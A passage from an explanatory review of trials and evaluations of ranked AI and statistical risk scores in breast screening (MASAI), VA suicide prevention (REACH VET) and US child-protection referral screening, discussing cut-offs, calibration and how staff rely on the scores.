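LungIMPACT found no significant difference in the number of cancers or their stage at diagnosis between days with and without prioritization. This is some indirect evidence that the alerts did not cause readers to overlook many more cancers in unflagged X-rays. But the AI marked 503 of the 558 cancers as abnormal, leaving only 55 among the X-rays it called normal, so even a large change in accuracy on those X-rays would have been hard to detect.

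Hospitals could measure how flags affect accuracy by turning them off at random. *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (2022) describes a trial that did this for head scans and compared how many haemorrhages radiologists missed with and without a flag. The trial covered only scans that the AI classified as positive, so it could show whether a flag helps radiologists find bleeding but not whether a missing flag makes them careless.

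The largest trial of reading order, CO-OPS, did not involve AI. In England's breast screening programme, two people usually read each mammogram, and both might miss cancers near the end of a batch if their attention faded at the same point. In the trial, published in 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the second reader go through some batches in the same order as the first and others in reverse. It covered almost 1.2 million women at 46 centres. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same, which was not a significant difference.

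In a 2024 analysis of the trial, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers became faster and more accurate as they worked through a batch, raising fewer false alarms with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. A late position therefore does not seem harmful in itself, at least for experienced readers of mammograms. But the batches were not sorted by suspicion, so readers could not infer a woman's risk from her position, and cancers did not become rarer towards the end.

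In a 2024 study, *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms Based on Characteristics That Promote Visual Adaptation*, Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists read faster and distinguished cancers slightly better when mammograms were ordered from the least dense breasts to the densest than when the order was random. This is probably because their eyes adapted to similar images. Sorting by risk could lose this benefit by putting very different images next to each other.

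Few of the AI studies measured harm to cases at the bottom of the list. Baltruschat and colleagues measured the added delay, but only in a simulation. O'Neill's study and *Advanced machine learning in action* give waiting times for unflagged scans, but comparing them with the times for flagged scans does not show how much of the wait reordering caused. Sridharan and colleagues report times for normal X-rays, but the drafted reports also affected those times. Neither these studies nor LungIMPACT compared how accurately people read unflagged cases in sorted and unsorted lists.

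Like the trial of ranks and probabilities, such a comparison would need at least 290 problem cases in each group to detect a rise in missed problems from 20% to 30%. If one in 80 unflagged scans shows bleeding, each group would need about 23,000 unflagged scans. Someone would also have to check these scans independently, because a scan with a haemorrhage that both the AI and the radiologist missed would otherwise count as normal.

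## Using rank to decide how much review a case gets

In a sorted worklist, a case's position determines how soon someone looks at it. Some services instead use position to decide how much review a case gets. They divide the AI's scores into bands, each meant to hold a fixed share of a reference population, and give each band a different kind of review. For example, one radiologist might read the scans in the lowest 90% of scores, and two might read those in the top 10%.

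A band is a relative report because it places a case among those in the reference population. Unlike a rank such as "third of 40", it need not depend on which other cases arrive that day. If the service keeps the same cut-offs, every case in a batch can fall in the top band. The service therefore has to choose a reference population and decide whether to move the cut-offs when that population changes.

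Breast screening in Sweden and suicide prevention among US veterans show two ways of using rank to decide how much review a case gets. In both, researchers compared care with and without the scoring system, but did not compare reporting a rank with reporting a probability.

### The 1-to-10 score in breast screening

MASAI, a randomized trial in southwest Sweden, tested whether an AI score could identify the mammograms that need only one reader instead of the usual two. It used Transpara, a commercial system made by ScreenPoint Medical.

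Transpara scores each suspicious region it finds in the images, up to a maximum of 98, and converts the highest of these scores into an examination score from 1 to 10. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversion as a proprietary look-up table. Two of its cut-offs are public for version 1.7, which MASAI used. A region that scores 60 or more gives the examination a 10, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The cut-off for an 8 appears to be just above 42, because *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) gives 42 as the threshold for the marks shown on examinations scoring 8 to 10. A mammogram whose most suspicious region scores 50 would therefore get an 8 or a 9, whatever the other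 mammograms that day look like.

ScreenPoint set the cut-offs so that about a tenth of screening examinations would get each score. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, an evaluation at another Swedish hospital group, describes the design as ten groups of equal size. But among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, 21.0% scored 1 and only 7.2% scored 10. A score of 5 covered roughly the 52nd to the 61st percentile, whereas on a true decile scale it would cover the 40th to the 50th.

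Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The researchers also wanted to flag the top 1%. They looked at the scores in the local screening population and chose a cut-off of 9.8 on the continuous version of the scale, which in practice flagged 1.2%. Lång and colleagues' figures show how much the bands differed:

| Examination score | Share of women | Readers | Recalled for tests | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
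|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76.2% | 1 | 0.9% | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 15.9% | 1 | 2.8% | 4.7 |
| 10, not flagged | 6.0% | 2 | 9.5% | 30 |
| 10, flagged | 1.2% | 2 | 38.6% | 278 |

Readers found cancer in only one in 14 of the women who scored 10 out of 10, even though that score sounds close to certain. The score also does not show the ninefold difference in cancer rate between flagged and unflagged examinations. The rates include only cancers found at screening, so the second reader may have raised them slightly in the top band.

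Hospitals that use the same scores can assign different numbers of readers to a mammogram. Linköping University Hospital uses the same scale but assigns two readers to every mammogram scored from 8 to 10 (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025, *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*). In the MASAI group above, this rule would have added 6,351 second readings. Single reading of those examinations found 30 cancers, and nobody knows how many more a second reader would have found.

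### Results of the MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) adds the final results after two years of follow-up.

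| Measure | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the small differences in recalls and false alarms were not significant. The unequal sizes of the score groups account for little of the reduction in readings. If exactly a tenth of women had scored 10, there would have been about 1,500 more readings, and the reduction would still have been 43%.

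The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them in the AI group. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, and the plausible range ran from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, which is within that limit. The difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases".

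Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Sensitivity therefore rose mainly because screening found more cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about the harmless ones, since they report that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that each group had only three low-grade cases of the most common non-invasive type.

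### Separating the score from the marks

Radiologists in the AI group saw each examination's score in the worklist and again beside the images. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks around suspicious regions, with a score for each region. The marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were supposed to turn them on only after reading the images themselves.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to bias them deliberately. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram came from a low-risk group, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it came from a high-risk group. They based this on the study in which radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Sorting cases this way might also make readers careless with those at the bottom of the list.

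The trial cannot show whether this worked, because the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible scores and the marks all at once. Readers also had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, a default similar to the one for top scores in Allegheny County's child-protection tool. But they recalled fewer than four in ten of these women, so they did not simply follow the AI.

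Other studies offer only indirect evidence about what caused MASAI's gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which radiologists who read alone found 13.8% more cancers with AI support that included marks. This suggests that marks could explain part of MASAI's gain, but the two studies differed in country and reading procedure. Hernström and colleagues cite Swedish and Hungarian studies in which adding AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that MASAI did better because its readers had both scores and marks as they read, though the software also differed.

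The researchers never ran the AI on the control group's mammograms, so nobody can yet compare the two groups' outcomes at the same score. If the researchers scored the stored images now, they could compare recalls and interval cancers among women with scores of 1 to 7. Readers in both groups saw no marks on images in that band, so any difference would come from the visible score or the missing second reader. A new trial would have to hide the score from some readers to separate those two effects.

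### REACH VET and the top 0.1%

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a much narrower band. Each month, its REACH VET programme uses a statistical model with 61 inputs from medical records to estimate every patient's chance of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. It then ranks patients by that estimate and flags the top 0.1% at each of 141 facilities. A coordinator alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment, contacts the patient and may help write a safety plan for a crisis.

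Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. On average, the top 0.1% contained 6,276 patients, of whom 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days. This rate was only 0.054%, or about one in 1,850, although it was 19 times the rate among all other patients. When the researchers also counted suicide attempts, the rate in the top 0.1% was 5.2%.

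Even with a perfect model, the probability of suicide in a group this size would be low. About 180 patients died by suicide each month, so if all of them had been in the top 0.1%, they would have made up only about 2.8% of that group. With the actual model, 98.1% of the deaths were outside the group, so if the programme had prevented every death among flagged patients, the monthly total would have fallen by only about 2%.

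### Evaluations of REACH VET

Patients often enter the top band when they are doing badly and then improve without extra help, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the programme's benefit. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) therefore also followed patients who ranked just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. They made the same comparison for the years before the programme began.

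The share of flagged patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points between the six months before flagging and the six months after. Among patients just below the cut-off, it fell by 4 points, a difference of 6 points. Before the programme, the falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. The programme's estimated effect is the gap between these differences, a reduction of 2 points.

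After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues put the reduction at 5 points. The groups were similar in age and sex, so it is surprising that the adjustment changed the estimate this much, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Flagged patients were also more likely to get a new safety plan and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits.

Neither this evaluation nor a longer one found an effect on deaths. The longer one, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), followed patients for up to two years. At two years, the plausible effect on suicide ranged from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. The study would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year, but it had 266,246 observations. The programme may therefore prevent some deaths, although nobody has shown this.

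### Acting on a high rank when the probability is low

By the threshold rule, a low probability can justify a review if the review takes few enough resources and the harm is serious enough. McCarthy and colleagues found that 0.28% of flagged patients died by suicide within six months. If outreach prevented a tenth of those deaths, the programme would have to flag about 3,600 patients to save one life. If it also prevented a tenth of the attempts and deaths in the first month alone, it would prevent one attempt or death for about every 190 patients flagged. The case for outreach therefore depends heavily on whether attempts are counted as well as deaths.

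In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) argue that the model should learn to predict suicide attempts. Attempts do lasting harm, are the most important predictor of a later suicide, and are common enough for a model to learn from. But Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often male and use more lethal methods than those who survive an attempt. A model that ranks patients well by their risk of an attempt could therefore direct outreach away from many of those likely to die.

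Harris and colleagues think the model's low accuracy may partly explain why the programme has not reduced deaths, and they call for a better model. With a better ranking, the programme would include more of the patients who would die without it, though most flagged patients would still have survived anyway. Clinicians could also still misread the result, since a top rank can sound alarming and a probability of 0.05% can sound negligible. They could also take the lack of a flag as reassurance. Harris and colleagues call unflagged patients "lower-risk" instead of "low-risk" because some of them are still in considerable danger.

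### When the population changes

MASAI kept its main cut-offs fixed on the AI's scale, while REACH VET recalculates its cut-off every month. The two methods therefore respond differently when the population changes.

A screening service that uses MASAI's rule might find that its patients' mammograms start to look more suspicious, while a mammogram with a given score is as likely as before to show cancer. Something like this may happen when a service uses the scale elsewhere. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, 10.6% of Australian women attending their first screening scored 10, compared with 7.2% in MASAI, although equipment and software may explain part of the gap. With fixed cut-offs, 10.6% of women would get a second reader, and each second reading would be as worthwhile as before. If the cut-off instead moved so that only the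 top 7.2% got a second reader, about a third of the women who scored 10 would lose theirs.

Suppose cancer becomes twice as common, but mammograms with and without cancer look the same as before. The risk at a score of 10 almost doubles, but the share of women who get that score barely changes, because nearly all women still do not have cancer.

The table applies both changes to Lång and colleagues' figures. It assumes that the risk of cancer never falls as the score rises.

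| Change | Cut-off | Women given a second reader | Cancers per 1,000 of these women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 7.2% | 72 |
| More suspicious mammograms | Fixed | 10.6% | 72 |
| More suspicious mammograms | Moving | 7.2% | At least 91 |
| Cancer twice as common | Fixed | 7.7% | 136 |
| Cancer twice as common | Moving | 7.2% | 136 to 145 |

Fixed cut-offs therefore keep the risk in each band steady only if a given score keeps its meaning. A software update can change that meaning. In Norwegian screening data, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 with version 1.7 of Transpara, and 93.5% scored 10 with version 2.1, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Scores can also vary without an update. Alström and colleagues took five X-rays of the same artificial breast at typical settings, and the score for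 the lump inside it ranged from 33 to 56, enough to cross from one risk category to another. A real examination uses the highest score from four images, which should make a misleadingly low score less likely.

REACH VET's moving cut-offs have kept its workload in proportion to its number of patients. Between 2018 and 2021, the number of patients rose from 6.28 to 6.86 million, and the number flagged each month rose from about 6,300 to 6,800. The monthly rate of suicide attempts and deaths also rose, from 35.6 to 39.5 per 100,000. If every patient's odds rose by the same factor, the rate in the top 0.1% would have risen from 5.2% to about 5.7%. Some patients just below the cut-off in 2021 would then have been at higher risk than some whom the programme flagged in 2018.

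The choice of reference population can matter even more than changes over time. Harris and colleagues found that patients who had recently been involved with the criminal justice system made up 0.8% of all patients but 11.8% of the top 0.1%, or 739 people a month. If the programme had ranked these patients only against one another, it would have flagged 49. REACH VET's separate cut-off for each facility can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A hospital with unusually high-risk patients uses a stricter cut-off, so a patient who transfers there could lose the flag without any change in risk.

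### Steady workload or steady risk

A moving cut-off suits a service that cannot easily add staff, because it follows the capacity rule of reviewing the highest-ranked cases until time runs out. Flagging more patients helps only if someone acts on the flags. When REACH VET began, clinicians completed a care evaluation for 46% of flagged patients. By December 2018 they did so for 88%, with about the same number of patients flagged each month. If the number had varied with the level of risk, clinicians might have received more flags than they could handle in months when risk was high.

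Flagging a constant number of patients can hide a growing need. The cut-off at 0.1% also does not mark a sharp drop in risk. In the years before the programme, 0.25% of patients in the top 0.1% died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.18% of those just below. If the cut-off were a fixed level of risk, patients at the same risk would get the same help in any month and at any hospital. Managers could also see from a rise in the number flagged that they needed more staff. But the service would have to check regularly that its probabilities were still calibrated, which is difficult when only three or four flagged patients die in a month.

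When more cases exceed a fixed risk threshold, the total workload grows proportionally less if every case gets some review anyway. If the share of women who score 10 rises from 7.2% to 10.6%, second readings increase by almost half, but total readings rise only from about 107 to 111 per 100 women. In REACH VET, the flagged patients are the programme's entire workload, so the same proportional increase would increase outreach by almost half.

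## Field trials of ranked risk scores in child protection

In breast screening and suicide prevention, a rule determines what happens to cases in the top band. Child-protection agencies in several US counties also put cases into bands, but they mostly let staff decide how to respond. These agencies receive more reports of suspected abuse and neglect than they can investigate. Staff have a few minutes to decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screen out" the report, which often means nobody contacts the family.

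The counties use related tools developed by Rhema Vaithianathan of the Auckland University of Technology and colleagues. Researchers have compared decisions made with and without the scores and recorded how staff talk about the scores. No study has randomly assigned some staff to see a rank and others a probability, so the evidence shows whether a score helps but not whether a probability would help more than a rank.

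### From a probability to a score

*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool used in a wealthy suburban county near Denver. A statistical model estimates the probability that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It uses 460 variables, most of them from child-welfare and benefits records. The tool converts this probability to a ventile score from 1 to 20, based on past referrals from greater Denver. Probabilities in the lowest 5% get a 1, and those in the highest 5% get a 20. A referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child.

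The score is therefore a relative report made from an absolute one, and the steps between scores are not equal:

| Tool | Score or label | Estimated chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | Below 9 | Under 5% within two years |
| Douglas County | 20 | 35% within two years |
| Another large Colorado county | 1 | Under 0.5% within two years |
| Another large Colorado county | 15 | 14% within two years |
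| Another large Colorado county | 20 | 48% within two years |
| Northampton County, Pennsylvania | "Very low" | About 1% within one year |
| Northampton County, Pennsylvania | "Very high" | 38% within one year |

In the second Colorado county, the chance of removal rises by about 14 percentage points between scores of 1 and 15, and by another 34 between 15 and 20. A reviewer who treats every step as equal will underestimate the difference between 15 and 20. The top score also corresponds to a 35% chance of removal in one county and 48% in the other. Douglas County families have a lower risk than those in greater Denver as a whole, so the county has more low scores than high ones, and a family with a score of 10 has a higher risk than the typical local family.

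The score also leaves out most of the new information in the current referral. The model counts the people named but does not use the description of what happened to the child. A first report of a serious injury can therefore get a low score, while a trivial report about a family with a long history can get a high one.

Vaithianathan and colleagues trained the model to predict removal if staff screen the referral in, so the percentage is not the risk to a child whom nobody visits. Removal is also a decision by the authorities, and a child can be harmed without being removed. To check that the score reflects danger as well as officials' decisions, the researchers looked at later deaths and near-deaths. Children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die. The ratio was 1.4 for Black children and 5.6 for Hispanic children, although the numbers were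 too small to establish a difference.

Past decisions in Douglas County suggested that staff could benefit from help. Staff had screened in 46% of children who would have scored 1, and the authorities later removed only 0.3% of those children from their homes. Staff had screened out more than 40% of children who would have scored 20, and 27% of those children were referred again and then placed outside the home.

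### A trial in Colorado

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested whether a score improves decisions in the second Colorado county. *Better Together?*, revised in February 2026, covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals over 17 months. They randomized whether a score was available for each household, and kept the same assignment if someone reported the family again.

Teams of about five people read each report aloud, looked up the score if they had access to it, and discussed the case until they agreed. They did not have to use the tool, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. The researchers then followed the children through hospital records, which the model had not used.

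| Hospital outcome | Average without the score | Change with the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an injury, per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions, per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits related to substance exposure, per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Admissions coded as maltreatment, per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% for overall harm | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

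An index that combines six hospital outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the index or the comparison of the worst 1%. The plausible range for injury admissions is from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% reduction. Earlier versions also reported highly significant evidence that gaps between groups of children had narrowed, but the researchers have since traced that result to a software error. The trial gives fairly good evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

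The teams investigated about 30% of the children whether or not the score was available, and they did not investigate high scorers more often. If the score protected children, it must have done so in some way other than by leading teams to investigate high scorers more often.

### How a score can help people who do not follow it

Grimon and Mills think the score led teams to focus on information that it did not contain. Teams could already look up nearly all of the family history that the model summarises. With the summary, they may have put less effort into gathering old facts and more into working out whether the new report showed a change. For instance, a high score based on reports from years ago might prompt someone to ask who looks after the child now.

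Several findings fit this account. When teams had the score, they mentioned siblings or custody more often in their notes (by 4.1 percentage points) and used more words about timing and change (by 4.3 points). Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams didn't. Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, such as those whose notes expressed uncertainty.

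Nobody investigated the children whom teams screened out, and chance decided which teams had the score, so lower harm among these children suggests that the score helped teams choose whom to leave alone. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, although this narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The difference was much larger among screened-out children who scored 20. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the score, but only 0.1 above when teams had it (*p* = 0.07 for the difference). Teams with the score investigated about as many high scorers as teams without it, but apparently different ones.

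The account has two weaknesses. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about family history. Teams without access also opened the tool and recorded that there was no score, so opening it was not enough to produce the benefit, but which number appeared might not have mattered much. The change in discussions was also small. Predictions of which teams had seen a score, based on the topics in their notes, had an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A trial that gave some teams a short written summary of family history, without a score, could separate the value of the summary from the value of the rank.

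Judged by how often they screened in high scorers, the teams would have appeared to under-rely on the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured this rule, it did not do detectably better than teams with access to the score. The teams had good reasons to depart from the ranking. State law requires them to investigate some allegations whatever the score, and forbids an investigation when a report does not describe abuse or neglect. Investigators had also visited 30% of the children with the highest score during the previous year, so another visit to them might have added little.

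The score may also have reduced needless investigations. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to screen in Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With it, they screened in both groups at comparable rates, and harm among the low-scoring Black children did not detectably rise. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and one group in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

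### A different response in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who had a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk. Little changed for children at lower risk. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment.

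| | Colorado | Northampton |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to investigate a report | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Who saw the score | A team that had to agree | Supervisors |
| Response to high scores | No more investigations | More services and foster-care placements |
| Later outcomes | Fewer signs of harm in hospital records, no clear change in new reports | Fewer new reports of maltreatment |

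The decision that each score supported may explain much of the difference. Whether to investigate depends heavily on what the caller has just alleged, which the Colorado model left out. A family's history may be a better guide to how much continuing attention or help it needs. The model's target, placement outside the home, is also closer to the decisions that changed in Northampton. A supervisor can also act on a score more easily than a team of five who have to agree.

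The results may conflict less than they seem to. Only 2% of the children in the Colorado trial were removed from home. The trial had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals, so it could easily have missed an increase among high scorers like the one in Northampton.

More placements alone do not show that supervisors relied on the score appropriately. If a high predicted risk of removal leads a supervisor to remove a child, the prediction comes true whether or not the child was in danger. The fall in new reports is better evidence that high-risk families had previously received too little attention. But new reports are an imperfect measure of harm, and placing a child elsewhere may reduce the chance of another report about the home. In Colorado, new reports from police fell by 12.5% and those from educators rose by 7.6%, though neither change was statistically significant.

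Northampton's earlier use of its tool shows how a low score can remove a safeguard. According to *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, from LehighValleyNews.com, front-line staff at first did not see the score. Supervisors checked every report that staff wanted to screen out, but they did not have to read the file if the score was between 1 and 8. If both the screener and the model underestimated a serious case, nobody else had to read the file. This over-reliance comes from the procedure, so training supervisors to question the AI would not prevent it.

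### What caseworkers did with the numbers

Trials can show that a score changed decisions, but they seldom record the discussions behind those decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts covering 207 referrals, from Douglas County team meetings held soon after the tool was introduced. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see the scores.

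The caseworkers' screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the estimated chance of removal at every score. They therefore had both a relative and an absolute report, but they discussed only the score. The screen in the Colorado trial also showed the chance of removal, and teams there seem to have talked only about the number from 1 to 20. Adding a probability to a screen evidently does not ensure that people use it. However, both screens made the score more prominent, so the same people might have discussed the percentage if it had been displayed in larger type.

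Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores "useless". Caseworkers could have used the percentages to interpret these scores. With the 5% threshold from the earlier ten-case example, an 8 in Douglas County would be a slight reason not to investigate, while a 12 would probably be a reason to investigate. The allegation would often matter more, but mid-range scores would not be neutral. Eiermann and colleagues found no team that used a threshold like this. They suggest that caseworkers either overlooked the percentages or saw too little difference between neighbouring ones.

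When a score agreed with the team's view, the caseworkers accepted it without question. The agreement may have given them too much confidence, because the team and the model had both used the same family history. When a score disagreed, caseworkers usually explained why the tool must be wrong. Some of their reasons were good. In one case they screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns behind it. Other reasons were based on misunderstandings of the tool. One caseworker attributed a low score to a parent's single drink-driving charge, although the model did not use parents' criminal records.

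Only two high scores changed a decision. In one case, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led them to take the uncertain evidence about a child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about screening out an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already reviewing another report about the child. Both changes increased scrutiny, which would reduce missed cases if the scores were right but add needless investigations if not.

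Two changes may be a larger share than they appear, because many of the 207 referrals had no visible score. Eiermann and colleagues also report no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. Based on it, the odds of an investigation could be about three times higher at a score of 20 than at a score of 1, or several times lower. The transcripts do not cover what happened to the children afterwards, so they cannot show how often ignoring the score was a mistake.

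The timing of the score may have encouraged caseworkers to defend their first view. Before the launch, the county and the developers tried showing it at the start of the discussion and after a preliminary decision. Some staff worried that a team that saw a high score first would screen the case in without further thought, and the county chose to show it after the preliminary decision. This protects against over-reliance, but people who have already agreed on a decision may be reluctant to reopen it. In the Colorado trial, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before discussing it, which may have made it easier to use the score as a prompt. No trial has compared the two orders.

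In a separate randomized trial of the Douglas County tool, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman found that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases, which agrees with the two changed decisions in the transcripts. The trial does not settle whether the tool helped children. Grimon and Mills note that the pandemic disrupted the trial and that it was too small to detect effects on later outcomes.

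### A score that only morning teams could see

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk score in December 2021. The county's computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, and this technical limit accidentally created a comparison between meetings with and without the score. Vaithianathan had led the development of this kind of tool, so the study is not an independent evaluation.

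Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score made teams less likely to screen in lower-risk referrals but no more likely to screen in high-risk ones. In their most fully adjusted model, the reduction was about 9 percentage points for the "low" and "medium" categories, with little change for "very low". The effect faded over time, even though use of the tool seemed to increase. Teams may have learned to anticipate the score, or they may have looked at it but stopped taking it into account.

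The comparison is much weaker than a randomized trial. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, but the two groups received somewhat different kinds of reports. The researchers could not tell which meetings before the launch were in the morning or afternoon, so nobody knows how large this gap was without the score. The paper describes its method as a comparison of changes over time, but acknowledges that this missing information made one impossible. If the effect is real, low scores may have spared some families an unnecessary investigation or led teams to overlook some children in danger, but the study cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

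The screen in this county also showed a colour and a label, from green for "very low" to red for "very high". Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just below and just above the boundaries between labels. Teams were more likely to screen in referrals just above the boundary for "very high" and to choose a formal investigation for them. Unexpectedly, teams were less likely to screen in referrals just above the boundary between "very low" and "low". Haim and Vaithianathan found no effect at most other boundaries.

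Two referrals just either side of a boundary have nearly the same estimated risk, so a jump in investigations there would be a response to the display. Like the mock jurors in the experiments on risk formats, the teams may have acted more readily on a label than on a number. But one result in the expected direction and one in the opposite, out of several comparisons, could also be chance. The label, the colour and sometimes the score changed together, so readers cannot tell from the study which of them mattered.

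The boundaries correspond to model outputs of 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.73. These are very unlikely to be calibrated probabilities of removal. About a sixth of the referrals in the comparison were labelled "very high", so calibrated outputs would mean removals in at least 12% of all cases, but the actual rate within two years was about 2%. If the county had printed the outputs as percentages, staff who took them literally would have greatly overestimated the risk. The ventile score kept the order without showing the inflated numbers.

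### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

All these counties followed Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the county's system, in use since August 2016, as the first of its kind in child-welfare decisions. In the original version, one model estimated the chance of removal and another estimated the chance of a new report. The system converted both results to ventile scores and showed staff the highest score for any child in the referral.

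Two families could therefore both score 19, one because removal was likely and the other because someone would probably report the family again. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the same department, explains that later versions stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

A software fault in the original version of the tool gave researchers an unusual chance to study over-reliance. When staff looked up a family, the system sometimes entered zeros for facts that were in the records, so it displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with scores recalculated afterwards. Most of the errors were small. Staff changed their decisions when the tool arrived, but they were less likely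 to follow it when the score was wrong.

This is encouraging, because staff could still read the records and hear what the caller said, but it does not show that they recognised the errors. Staff can follow wrong scores less often and still rely on them too much. Suppose a correct score would be 15, the screen shows 8, and a worker's own reading of the file suggests 15. If she averages the two, she arrives at 11.5. She has departed from the wrong score without suspecting a fault, but it has still lowered her estimate. If the screen had shown 15, averaging would have led her to agree with it fully.

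*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) analyzes the same fault more fully and considers whether the scores were too high or too low. When the score was too low, staff generally avoided screening out children they should have screened in. Over-reliance was slight and appeared mainly where the tool made it harder to screen a case out. In both analyses, a score is wrong if it differs from the one correct data would have produced, so even a score that counts as correct can be a poor guide to a particular child.

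### When a high score sets the default

The original Allegheny tool marked a referral as a "mandatory screen-in" if its removal score was 18 or more, but staff could still screen the case out with a supervisor's approval. Such a rule turns a relative report into a recommendation and makes it harder to disagree with the score than to agree. That could reduce under-reliance when the score is right, but it could also explain why Fogliato and colleagues saw a little over-reliance on wrong scores in this group.

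Staff followed the rule for 61% of the marked referrals, screening them in, and made exceptions for the other 39%. This percentage does not establish whether staff relied on the tool too little, since an exception may be sensible if the agency is already working with the family or if the new report is trivial. To judge the rule, researchers would need to know what happened to the children whose referrals were screened out and whether investigators helped the others.

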